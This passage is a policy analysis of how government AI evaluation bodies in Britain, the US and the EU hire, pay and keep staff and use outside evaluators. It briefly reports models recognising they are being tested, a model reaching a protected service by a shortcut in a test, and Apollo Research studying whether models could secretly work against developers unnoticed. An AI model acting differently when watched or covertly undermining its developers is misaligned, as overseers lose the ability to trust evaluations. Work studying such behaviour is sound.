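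This is a poor deal for an engineer with other offers. Someone who applied in August 2026 could wait until well into 2027 to learn whether a job exists, and would then have to move to Brussels for a contract that might end after a year. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while waiting for the office. The office has also been slow to fill senior posts. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. By summer 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as its chief scientific adviser.

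The EU uses a common test to treat candidates from 27 countries alike, and a database so that the AI Office can fill several vacancies from one call. The office still recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024 under this process, and its safety unit attracted people from Google and UK AISI. But at least two of the office's staff moved to UK AISI in 2025, although only the AI Office had a law to enforce.

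The Commission could speed up hiring and still keep the citizenship rule. It could test technical candidates on AI work instead of general selection questions, give them a date for a decision, and offer longer first contracts. UK AISI's experience suggests that a recruitment regulator will accept a faster process if someone proposes specific safeguards and reports on how they work.

### Nationality, security clearance and location

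Nationality rules restrict hiring at the American centre and the AI Office much more than at UK AISI. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, although its other jobs follow the civil service's nationality rules. The American centre accepts only US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. An Indian engineer working in London could apply to UK AISI but not to the American centre or the AI Office.

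The AI Office can recruit from 27 countries, but Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that many of the best European researchers have left for the United States. British researchers lost their eligibility with Brexit. The office also faces pressure to balance nationalities, which Baneth thinks is an informal political wish, not a legal requirement. In a unit of 36 people, even an informal balance could make it harder to hire the two best hacking specialists if they come from the same country.

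The American rule has a practical justification, because some of the centre's tests take place in classified settings and foreigners generally can't get a US security clearance. But plenty of evaluation work is not secret, and UK AISI requires clearance only for certain jobs.

Clearance still limits what foreign hires can do at UK AISI. The two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A Canadian researcher who moved to London in January 2027 could start testing models at once, but probably couldn't get one of the lower clearances until 2029 or the highest until 2037. Until then, colleagues with clearance would have to handle any secret intelligence about how attackers work. In Washington, President Trump's June 2026 order classified the process of measuring hacking ability, which makes uncleared staff less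 useful there too. Clearance is probably least of a problem in Brussels, because the AI Office's call doesn't list it as a requirement.

Location is a bigger disadvantage for the AI Office. Pal said European specialists who stay in Europe often choose London, Paris or other centres of AI research over Brussels. UK AISI has an office in central London, near Google DeepMind, and lets people work partly from home or from government offices in six other cities. The American centre has offices in Washington and San Francisco, and the San Francisco office is close to most of the companies it tests. But its staff work in person, and the federal pay cap is the same in San Francisco as in cheaper cities.

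### Conflicts of interest

People who have worked at an AI company know how its models fail, but they may also own its shares or hope to return. Collin Burns was the Commerce Department's choice to head the American centre, but his dismissal after four days showed how much trouble such ties can cause.

US criminal law forbids federal employees from taking part in official decisions that would affect their financial interests. An evaluator who owns shares in Anthropic must normally sell them or stay out of tests of Claude. Selling shares in a private company can be difficult, and an employee who leaves the company usually loses any shares they haven't yet earned. The government can let people who must sell defer the capital gains tax. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, an America First Policy Institute brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, lists divestment rules, pay caps and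 slow hiring among the reasons government can't compete with industry.

Keeping someone out of certain tests weakens a small team considerably. If the centre's hacking team had four people and one had to avoid Anthropic's models, it would lose a quarter of its staff for those tests, including the person who knew the models best. UK AISI, with about 90 technical staff, can absorb such absences more easily. Conflict-of-interest rules also apply to the AI Office's posts, and they matter more in Brussels than in London because an AI Office test can lead to a fine. A company would surely object if a tester owned shares in its competitor.

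Relaxing the rules would bring in more candidates but make the results easier to challenge. A compromise would be to let former company staff help design tests for all models, while colleagues run and score the tests on their former employer's models.

### American pay caps and hiring drives

Most white-collar federal employees are paid under the General Schedule, which has 15 grades of ten steps each and a supplement that varies by region. The law capped base pay plus the supplement at $195,200 in 2025. In San Francisco, the supplement brings grade 15 to the cap at its third step, so an employee there could spend many years in the top grade without a meaningful rise.

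NIST has its own pay bands, which roughly follow the General Schedule's grades. The pay it plans for the centre is well below the cap. The 2027 budget request includes 34 new positions, most of them technical, at $143,913 or $169,279. One of the lower-paid posts is "Senior Cyber Offense Specialist", which requires much the same skills as attacking networks for a security company.

The government can pay more for some jobs. IFP points to NIST's authority to create senior scientific and professional posts, which could pay up to about $225,000 in 2025, and to appointments outside the competitive civil service. Salvador and colleagues say federal pay scales top out at around $250,000. They want Congress to create a special hiring authority for "Highly Qualified AI Experts", a name similar to one the Defense Department already uses to hire outside specialists for limited terms.

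Two administrations have also tried large recruitment drives. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI called for a rapid increase in AI talent across government, and the personnel office soon let agencies skip the usual ranking of candidates for several kinds of AI job. By mid-2024 the White House counted more than 200 hires. The drive showed that the government could recruit faster without matching industry pay, but many recruits went to agencies that wanted to use AI, not test it. The recruits were also still on probation, and therefore easy to dismiss, when the Trump administration began cutting the federal workforce in early 2025.

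The Trump administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year, mainly to modernise government systems. Salvador and colleagues still want Congress to fund it and add a part-time reserve. A reserve might suit evaluation, since a specialist could help for three weeks before a major release and then return to their usual job. However, their employer might be the company being tested. The American centre's careers page doesn't mention the Tech Force as a way to join, so the programme has probably done little for model testing so far.

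A hiring freeze now limits the centre's recruitment more than the pay cap does. In December 2025 the centre was looking for engineers, biologists and security experts, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered federal jobs, guest research posts and work through non-profits. By 30 September 2026 all six of its teams had stopped hiring, though one still took part in a research fellowship run by the National Academies. NIST doesn't explain the freeze, but the end of the technology-fund loan and the lack of a permanent director are plausible causes.

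### The $84 million estimate

IFP estimates that the American centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. IFP starts with a salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8, based on NIST's total spending per dollar of salary, to cover benefits, equipment, buildings and other running costs. This brings the cost per person to about $351,000 a year.

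IFP then divides the work into four parts. Dividing each budget by the cost per person shows how many people it would pay for:

| Work | Annual cost | People |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
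| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

The rest of the $84 million pays for support staff, overheads, contracts and computing. IFP assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which brings the total to between $57 million and $61 million. It adds 10% for overheads, then 10% for contracts and 8% for computing, both calculated on the new total. These steps give $74–79 million, less than IFP's $84 million. To reach that figure, the centre would need about one support worker for every four technical staff, or 184 people in all.

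IFP expects the centre to spend heavily on building tests at first and then move the builders to other work, because the tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". That lifespan is the assumption most likely to be wrong. In 2026, models solved UK AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, seven months after first completing its easier one. If hard tests last months instead of years, the centre would need most of those 70 people permanently and might need more.

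IFP's salary assumption affects the total less than it might seem. IFP acknowledges that a flat $195,200 is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. The figure is also higher than the average of about $152,000 that NIST plans to pay technical staff. But paying 20 senior researchers $225,000 each would add only about $1.4 million to the total, even with all of IFP's percentage additions included. The obstacle to paying senior people more is the law rather than the cost.

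IFP's allowance for running costs may be too low, judging by NIST's plans. NIST wants $16.05 million for the 34 new positions. It expects to fill them gradually, so they would amount to 25 full-time staff in the first year, at about $642,000 each. If all 34 people worked the whole year and other spending stayed the same, the cost per person would fall to about $522,000. IFP's figures come to $456,000 per person in total. At NIST's rates, a staff of 184 would cost between $96 million and $118 million.

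The two budgets differ mainly in non-salary spending. Salaries make up only 23% of NIST's request, which includes $3 million for research contracts and $1.8 million for equipment. Some of the equipment may be a one-off purchase, which would lower the cost in later years. IFP may have counted some overheads twice, because its multiplier of 1.8 already covers running costs and IFP then adds another 10%. Without that 10%, its estimate would fall to about $76 million.

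The computing budget, about $5.7 million a year, looks adequate for running tests. It would pay for some 34,000 runs on Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168. It would cover little of the cost of training large models for research or building the centre's own secure data centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre with dedicated high-security computing, which it estimates would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

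A comparison with UK AISI also suggests that IFP's estimate includes a reasonable number of people but too few support staff. UK AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Many of the other 160 presumably worked on policy or with companies and foreign governments, jobs that IFP counts in its four parts. But if even 40 were support staff, UK AISI would have had nearly one for every five other staff, a higher ratio than IFP's.

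IFP makes a weaker comparison when it says the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave the work the same share of its government budget as Britain does. Federal spending is only about four times British public spending, so the same share would be nearer $350 million, unless IFP measured the two budgets more narrowly.

For the full list of tasks, $84 million seems more likely to be too low than too high, and about $100 million is easier to defend. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, gave a similar figure, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Congress could also shorten the list. Representing American interests in international standards bodies, for example, may be worth paying for, but it doesn't help test models for dangerous capabilities such as the ability to attack a hospital.

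IFP's cheaper version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, close to the $27 million in NIST's request. It could run basic evaluations and set simple standards but would have little time to work with industry or foreign partners. NIST expects the centre to publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 if it gets the extra money, rather than four, and twelve a year from 2029. The target doesn't specify whose models, so the centre could meet it without publishing anything about an American one.

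## Keeping staff and what they know

The 34 new posts in NIST's budget request would do little for the American centre if experienced staff left as fast as new ones arrived. Even a fully staffed team can lose knowledge. An engineer at an evaluation body might build a mock network, work out which of a model's shortcuts count as cheating, and then take another job. A colleague can repeat the test the following week if the code, the scoring rules and the reasons behind them are in a shared system. But if the engineer kept most of this in their head, the body may have to build a new test, even if it fills the post quickly. The body can also lose the knowledge by moving the engineer to policy work before anyone else has learned to run the network.

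### Who has left

None of the three bodies appears to publish a turnover rate for its technical staff. Staff totals are a poor substitute because they show only the net change. UK AISI had about 90 technical staff in August 2025 and later reported more than 100. That growth could mean ten hires and no departures, or 30 hires and 20 departures. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the American centre had "experienced departures" but gave no number.

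The public record consists mainly of individual moves that somebody announced or reported:

| Who | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist | UK AISI | Resolution, a new non-profit |
| Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, researchers | UK AISI | Resolution |
| Oliver Ilott, founding director | UK AISI | Interim head of AI at the science department |
| Tom Reed, who tested models before release | UK AISI | GovAI, a think tank, then the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity |
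| Friederike Grosse-Holz | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
| At least two staff | EU AI Office | UK AISI |
| Elizabeth Kelly, first director | US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic |

Only one of these moves was to an AI company. That is weak evidence about the overall pattern, because founders have to announce a new non-profit, while an engineer who joins OpenAI may only update a LinkedIn page. Reed's move is public because he introduced himself to 80,000 Hours listeners.

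Some of the moves did the public little harm. Ilott was promoted within the department that then housed the institute, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, so ministers gained an official who knew how the tests worked. A tester who moves from Brussels to London still works for a government, although the EU's enforcers are worse off.

The move to Resolution is more serious because several people from one team left together. Resolution works on alignment, making AI systems do what people intend. Its founders include three people from UK AISI, and more of the institute's Alignment Team joined them, according to Resolution. That team ran the £30 million Alignment Project. Colleagues usually know roughly what a single departing member was doing, but if half the team goes, there may be nobody left who remembers why it chose one line of research over another.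 Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. It admits that experienced researchers are already scarce and that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as everyone else.

### NIST's losses in 2025

In February 2025 the Trump administration planned to dismiss 497 NIST employees who were still on probation, according to *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025). NIST had about 3,400 staff. Federal employees are typically on probation for their first year, and the US AI Safety Institute was only about a year old, so most of its staff were at risk of dismissal, Fortune (2025) reported. Frazier expected the plan to discourage other experts from joining the government.

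The dismissals that followed were much smaller. Axios (2025) reported in March that NIST had dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the offices that handle semiconductor subsidies, and that none were technical staff. The Office of Rep. McClain Delaney said members of Congress feared that scientists and postdoctoral researchers would be next. A court eventually ruled that the government's mass firings of probationary employees were illegal, but it did not order agencies to rehire many of those workers.

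NIST lost far more people in less visible ways. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) used federal personnel data to show that the agency shrank by 17% in 2025. More than 700 people left, about one in five. Only about 80 of them took the government's main resignation offer, and the data show no formal layoffs at NIST. A federal freeze almost stopped hiring. New staff made up no more than 2% of the workforce at the science agencies Zhang examined, so about nine or ten people left NIST for each one who joined.

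These figures cover the whole agency, including people who work on building materials and atomic clocks. The AI centre may have been better or worse at keeping people than the agency as a whole, but its staff worked under the same freeze and could see colleagues leaving.

Between December 2024 and the end of 2025, 10,109 employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left the government, according to *The Unraveling of Public Science* by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the civil service. Official records class most of these departures as voluntary, but the Partnership thinks many people left because they feared dismissal, disagreed with policy or accepted a buyout. Voluntary departures can do more damage than a layoff of the same size because the people with the best offers elsewhere tend to go first, and AI specialists have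 better offers than almost anyone.

Cuts to White House biodefence staff give some idea of the consequences of losing staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials had orders to produce a revised policy by August 2025 and had not done so a year later. The few people working on biodefence kept changing, and at one point included a junior fellow who had no security clearance and so could not have read the classified evidence. Political disagreement may also have caused some of the delay.

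### How many posts stand empty

Suppose a team has 36 posts, the size of the AI Office's safety unit in July 2026, loses 20% of its staff each year, which is close to NIST's rate in 2025, and waits nine months for each replacement. With every post filled, it would lose about seven people a year and need seven hires to stay the same size.

The average number of empty posts is the number of departures a year multiplied by the time each post stays empty. That gives 7.2 × 0.75 = 5.4. The true figure is slightly lower, since nobody can resign from a post that is already empty:

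empty posts = 36 × (0.2 × 0.75) ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 0.75) ≈ 4.7

So about five posts are empty at any time. If new staff work at half speed for their first six months while they learn the job, the team loses the equivalent of another 1.6 posts, which leaves it with the capacity of a little under 30 people.

| Staff who leave each year | Empty posts if hiring takes nine months | Empty posts if hiring takes three months | Original staff left after three years |
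|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 0.9 | 73% |
| 20% | 4.7 | 1.7 | 51% |
| 30% | 6.6 | 2.5 | 34% |

(The last column assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave.)

A team that loses 30% of its staff a year but hires in three months has the same number of empty posts as one that loses 10% and hires in nine. After three years, however, the first has kept about a third of its original members and the second nearly three-quarters. Faster hiring, such as UK AISI negotiated, can fill the posts but can't replace the knowledge of the people who left.

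### Why people leave and what keeps them

Pay must account for some departures, since an AI company can offer several times a government salary, but it doesn't explain Irving's. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026) gives family reasons and a wish to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and calls the institute "my favourite job to date".

Non-profits have also become stronger competitors for staff. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. The grant is nearly twice UK AISI's estimated annual budget. Resolution says it pays well above the norms for non-profits and universities but won't match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. Researchers who would never work for an AI company can therefore leave government for an organisation that shares their aims and probably pays better.

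Fixed-term contracts force out even people who want to stay. The AI Office's new contract staff can work there for six years at most. If all 36 people in a unit had such contracts and nobody resigned, six would have to leave each year on average, a turnover of nearly 17%. People hired together might also leave together. If the 27 technology specialists who joined after the 2024 recruitment rounds have the same kind of contract, any who are still there will reach the limit around 2030, unless they get permanent posts first.

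This is poorly suited to the AI Office's legal work, because a fine can come years after the conduct. The official who ran the decisive test may have left before the company appeals, and lawyers would then have to defend the test's token limit with help from someone who didn't choose it.

A lack of senior technical posts has a similar effect. A gifted tester who reaches the top of a pay scale has to become a manager or leave. The AI Office's contract posts are for "auxiliary tasks", so they don't seem to lead to running the safety unit. Transformer reported that the unit still had no head in autumn 2025, which left its first recruits without a leader to argue for their work.

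Political upheaval is hard to separate from the other causes. Since early 2025, staff at the American centre have faced the threat of mass dismissal, two name changes and the loss of two directors within four months. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained of a "climate of unpredictable leadership" (Khanna, 2026). Transformer suggests that writing the centre into law would give it the stability to attract more talent, although a statute can't stop a White House from removing a director.

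The June 2026 halt to reports on models may also have driven people away. Researchers find jobs partly through their publications, so testers whose best work stays secret have little to show future employers. This is only a plausible guess, because nobody has publicly linked a departure from the centre to the halt. Intelligence agencies keep scientists who can't publish, but they recruit people who expect secrecy from the start.

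A government evaluator can, however, offer staff influence. Irving recalls being asked, within days of arriving, to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at the 2024 summit in South Korea. Few company researchers get to do such work so soon after starting. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving had already given the need for better coordination as a reason for going into government. *Reflections on AISI* adds that the institute's internal friction has fallen because officials who get results tend to gain more freedom. That piece also advertised Irving's old job, so it probably emphasizes the attractions.

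Access to unreleased models, which UK AISI already advertises to recruits, may become a stronger attraction. Resolution expects that some of the most advanced models will not be widely available until long after they are built, and thinks companies may refuse to share them with outsiders who lack strong security. A researcher who wants to study such a model would then have to work for its developer, for a government that can test it, or for one of the few non-profits that companies trust.

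### Working for the companies before and after

Staff hired from AI companies have knowledge of current models that goes out of date unless newer hires follow, so some movement in both directions between companies and government is useful. The usual worry is that an evaluator who hopes to work for a company will go easy on it.

The best evidence for this worry comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. A firm might simply have hired people who understood its technology and saw its merits, but the examiners were also more generous to other firms that were likely employers. The patents they granted in this way later received fewer citations, which suggests that the patents were weaker.

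Research on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, suggests the opposite. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later moved to private firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps because winning could impress an employer. Those based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

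AI evaluation probably has both incentives. Finding a clever way round a company's safeguards shows the company how skilled a tester is, so testers who hope to work there should look harder for flaws. That hope is more dangerous when the work calls for judgement, such as deciding whether nine successes out of twelve justify the word "reliably". The patent study had thousands of decisions to compare. Government teams produce a few dozen evaluations a year, mostly as a group, so outsiders would struggle to detect the same bias even if it were large.

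People who leave government can also take their contacts to AI companies. openDemocracy criticised Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British government, for joining Anthropic, saying that he had the phone number of every senior politician who mattered. Rishi Sunak, who set up UK AISI as Prime Minister, works with Anthropic too. He still defends public testing, and said in an interview that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Neither man ran the institute's tests, so they can mainly offer a company an understanding of government and access to people in it. Such access has a market value, as Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012): lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about a quarter of their revenue when the senator left office.

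### Cooling-off and shareholding rules

Cooling-off rules limit what people may do after they leave public service. US criminal law permanently bars former federal employees from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they worked on in depth, which could include the evaluation of that company's model. Senior officials also can't lobby their old agency for a year after they leave. Former employees can still work for the company and advise it behind the scenes. Employees who are negotiating for a job with a company must stay out of official decisions that affect it.

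In Britain, senior civil servants need approval for new jobs for up to two years after leaving. For junior staff the period is usually one year, and they need approval only if the job raises particular concerns, such as past official dealings with the employer. The department can impose a waiting period or forbid lobbying, but it has little legal power to enforce either. EU officials must tell their institution about any new job they plan to take within two years of leaving, and the institution can attach conditions or refuse.

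None of these rules would have covered most of the bias the patent study found, because the examiners favoured firms that might hire them one day. Banning staff from working for any AI company for a year after they leave would remove that motive, but few engineers would take a government post if it later kept them out of their profession for that long. Their skills would also be out of date by the end of the ban. A government could instead pay departing staff through a break of perhaps three months, and have a colleague with no plans to leave check the wording of each report.

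Shares create a conflict of interest while an official is still in office. British civil servants must declare holdings that their work could affect and sell them if told to. EU staff may not keep an interest in a company under their institution's authority if that interest could impair their independence. American officials must normally sell their shares or stay out of decisions that affect them. The American rule also covers the financial interests of any organisation on whose board the official sits.

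Paul Christiano is a current example. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then worked on model testing at the American centre under two presidents. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and holds a large stake in it, has appointed him to its board. He remains a senior technical adviser at the centre but will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Excluding him from evaluations of other companies' models is sensible, because a bad report on Anthropic's model could benefit OpenAI. But evaluating models is the centre's main job, so although it has kept one of the most experienced people in the field on its staff, he can no longer do the work he knows best there.

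### Keeping the knowledge

The most developed store of knowledge at any of the three bodies is Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI released to the public in April 2024. An Inspect evaluation consists mainly of a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should attempt them, and a method for scoring the result. The software logs each message, tool call and score. A newcomer can rerun a departed colleague's test on a new model by changing little more than the model's name, and can read the old logs to see how earlier models behaved. In November 2024 the institute added Inspect Evals, a public collection of dozens of ready-made tests.

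Giving the software away also helps with staffing. METR, an independent evaluator, replaced its own testing platform with Inspect, so someone who moves from METR to UK AISI already knows the tools. Outside users also find and fix errors that the institute would otherwise have to fix itself.

Inspect is less useful for the most sensitive work. UK AISI can't publish a realistic test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and a public hacking test soon becomes less useful because developers may train on it, even by accident. Code also doesn't record judgement. The log of a run on Zero Energy would show a model reaching a protected service directly, but only someone who knew the intended design would recognise that as a configuration error.

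Written methods can capture some of that reasoning, including which ideas the team tried and dropped. The AI Office seems to take this seriously, since the European Commission's 2026 call asks for operations staff with experience of onboarding and knowledge management, and for paralegals who can maintain procedure manuals. These jobs are easy to cut when budgets are tight, but the office will need them more than most because it employs people on contracts that end after six years.

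Written procedures can also preserve mistakes. Until the July 2026 incident, UK AISI kept giving its agents open internet access because it had accepted the risk with weaker models. A team should therefore record the conditions under which a method is safe, such as the strongest model it had in mind, so that successors know when to reassess the method.

Overlapping postings let leavers pass on what nobody thought to write down. In the team of 36, a one-month overlap for each of seven leavers would cost seven months of salary a year, or about 0.6 of a post, which is small compared with five empty posts. Overlaps are hard to arrange because people rarely give nine months' notice. Fixed terms have one advantage here, since the AI Office knows years ahead when a contract must end and could start looking for a successor early. The only real protection against sudden resignations is to have two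 people who can run each important test.

Former staff can also continue to share some of their experience as advisers. Irving still advises UK AISI, although his interests are divided because he is also building an organisation that competes with it for staff. According to AISI, the 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes provided for "expert talent transfers", but neither government seems to have published how many people have moved under it.

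No public study appears to show how well any of these measures preserves knowledge at an AI evaluation body. A team could check for itself with little effort. Once a year, it could ask someone who had no part in building an old test to rerun it using only the written record, and see whether they get the same score. If they have to ask the original author a question, the answer is something the team would lose if that author left.

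The evidence on retaining staff is better. A technical career ladder lets specialists rise in pay and rank without managing anyone. The US Navy tried a version at two California laboratories from 1980, replacing narrow grades with broad pay bands and linking pay rises to performance. NIST began a similar experiment in 1988. Congress later made it permanent, and NIST's current pay bands are based on it. Evaluations of the two projects reported that the laboratories retained their best performers at higher rates than their weakest. But the gap between government and industry pay was far smaller then, and a broad band does little for an engineer already near the top of it.

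## Using outside experts

A government that can't hire or keep enough specialists can pay or borrow outsiders to do some of the work. All three evaluation bodies have ways to do this. The security company SpecterOps helped UK AISI build Zero Energy, the American centre has offered guest research posts, and the European Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model for the AI Office.

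In *Sharing Power* (1993), the American political scientist Donald Kettl argued that a government that contracts out has to know what to buy, whom to buy it from and what it has bought. In AI testing, a government can hire outside firms for most of the labour, such as building a mock network, writing hundreds of chemistry questions or running the same test 300 times. Officials still have to choose which threat to test for, decide which of the model's safeguards to leave on, and work out what the result means for a hospital or a bank.

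Officials also have to notice when the work is poor. A contractor could set a test's token limit too low, as the invented company Corvane did, and an official who had never run such a test would probably accept the report.

### Five kinds of outside help

| | Cost to the state | Speed | Access to closed models | Independence from developers | What the state learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Market price | Months to tender, then fast | Whatever the state can get for them | Depends on their other clients | What the contract makes them hand over |
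| Secondees | Salary, sometimes shared with the home employer | Weeks or months | The same as permanent staff | Poor if they will return to a developer | A lot, if they train colleagues |
| Expert panels | Fees for set tasks | Slow to appoint, then quick to consult | Documents the authority obtains | Depends on members' jobs | Judgement and good questions, but few new results |
| Licensed private auditors | Mainly the cost of licensing; developers pay for audits | Regular, once licensing exists | Set by law | Weaker if the developer picks and pays them | What the law makes them report |
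| Embedded evaluators | Usually nothing | Weeks or months for each assessment | The deepest, if the developer agrees | Often unpaid, but dependent on access | What survives redaction |

Secondees, who are lent by another employer for a fixed period, probably teach permanent government staff the most because they work beside them. American law lets agencies borrow people for two years, or four with an extension, from universities, state governments and some non-profits, but not from companies. Company staff would know more about the newest models, but someone returning to OpenAI next year couldn't credibly judge its models.

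Contractors have specialised skills that a small team might need for only a few weeks a year. In 2025 the Commission put about €9 million of AI safety work out to tender, with separate lots for subjects such as hacking and loss of control. Such contracts are much more useful if they require the contractor to hand over code and transcripts as well as a report. Otherwise, the state may have to pay again to repeat the test on the next model.

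A draft bill in Congress would create licensed auditors, which would move most of the cost to developers. But accounting shows the danger of letting a company pay its own auditor. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen more for consulting and other services than for the audit.

### Scale AI's chemistry benchmark

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, the first product of its research agreement with the American centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a substance. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them.

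Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even after recognising a question as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

The government chose chemistry, Scale built the test, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that officials must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This seems a sensible division of labour for a centre with roughly 25 staff. But the first benchmark took 20 months to appear after the two sides announced their partnership in February 2025. DualChem is also no substitute for the experiments with human participants that NIST's draft on uplift describes.

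Scale's independence is a harder problem. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of the company in June 2025. Scale keeps the test questions private so that models can't learn them in training, and Meta's rivals might want to know who at Scale can see them. The centre could reduce this concern by writing some questions itself, keeping them from Scale, and checking whether Meta's models do unusually well on Scale's questions compared with the centre's.

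### METR's team at Anthropic

Outside testers have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, because they arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff use it, and the risk depends partly on monitoring that outsiders can't see. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, as GPT-6 Astra did in UK AISI's replays. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in this argument.

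On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from the non-profit METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and fewer rights to publish.

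Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank examiner works for the government, has a legal right to see the bank's records, and reports to an authority that can issue orders. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, lacks independence, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

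On 5 November, METR published the first big result of its work inside Anthropic, which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on this, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

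METR's estimate from Anthropic's capability index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but adding other developers' models to the calculation reduced it to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. An official would want to see the evidence before choosing between these explanations, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment began in August under terms that let Anthropic remove any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it announced in October.

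Reports on AI companies can avoid heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions went unmentioned in the report. Details about the speed of a company's research are probably more sensitive, because competitors could learn from them.

Through METR's access, the public still learned something it probably would not have otherwise. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. After reading both versions, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated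 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The work took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a person-year, which would cost roughly $190,000 at IFP's rate of $351,000 per person-year. Almost any government could afford that, but it would also need the company's permission, which it can't easily buy.

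### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee level" access too. The pilot that followed looks much more restrictive, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
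|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, after redaction |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Lessons from work done mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, covering released models only |

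OpenAI gives assessors what it thinks each project needs, which can include source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with staff. Apollo has six people at the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project that starts in early December. Transluce's staff can read models' raw reasoning and many old test transcripts, but Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access.

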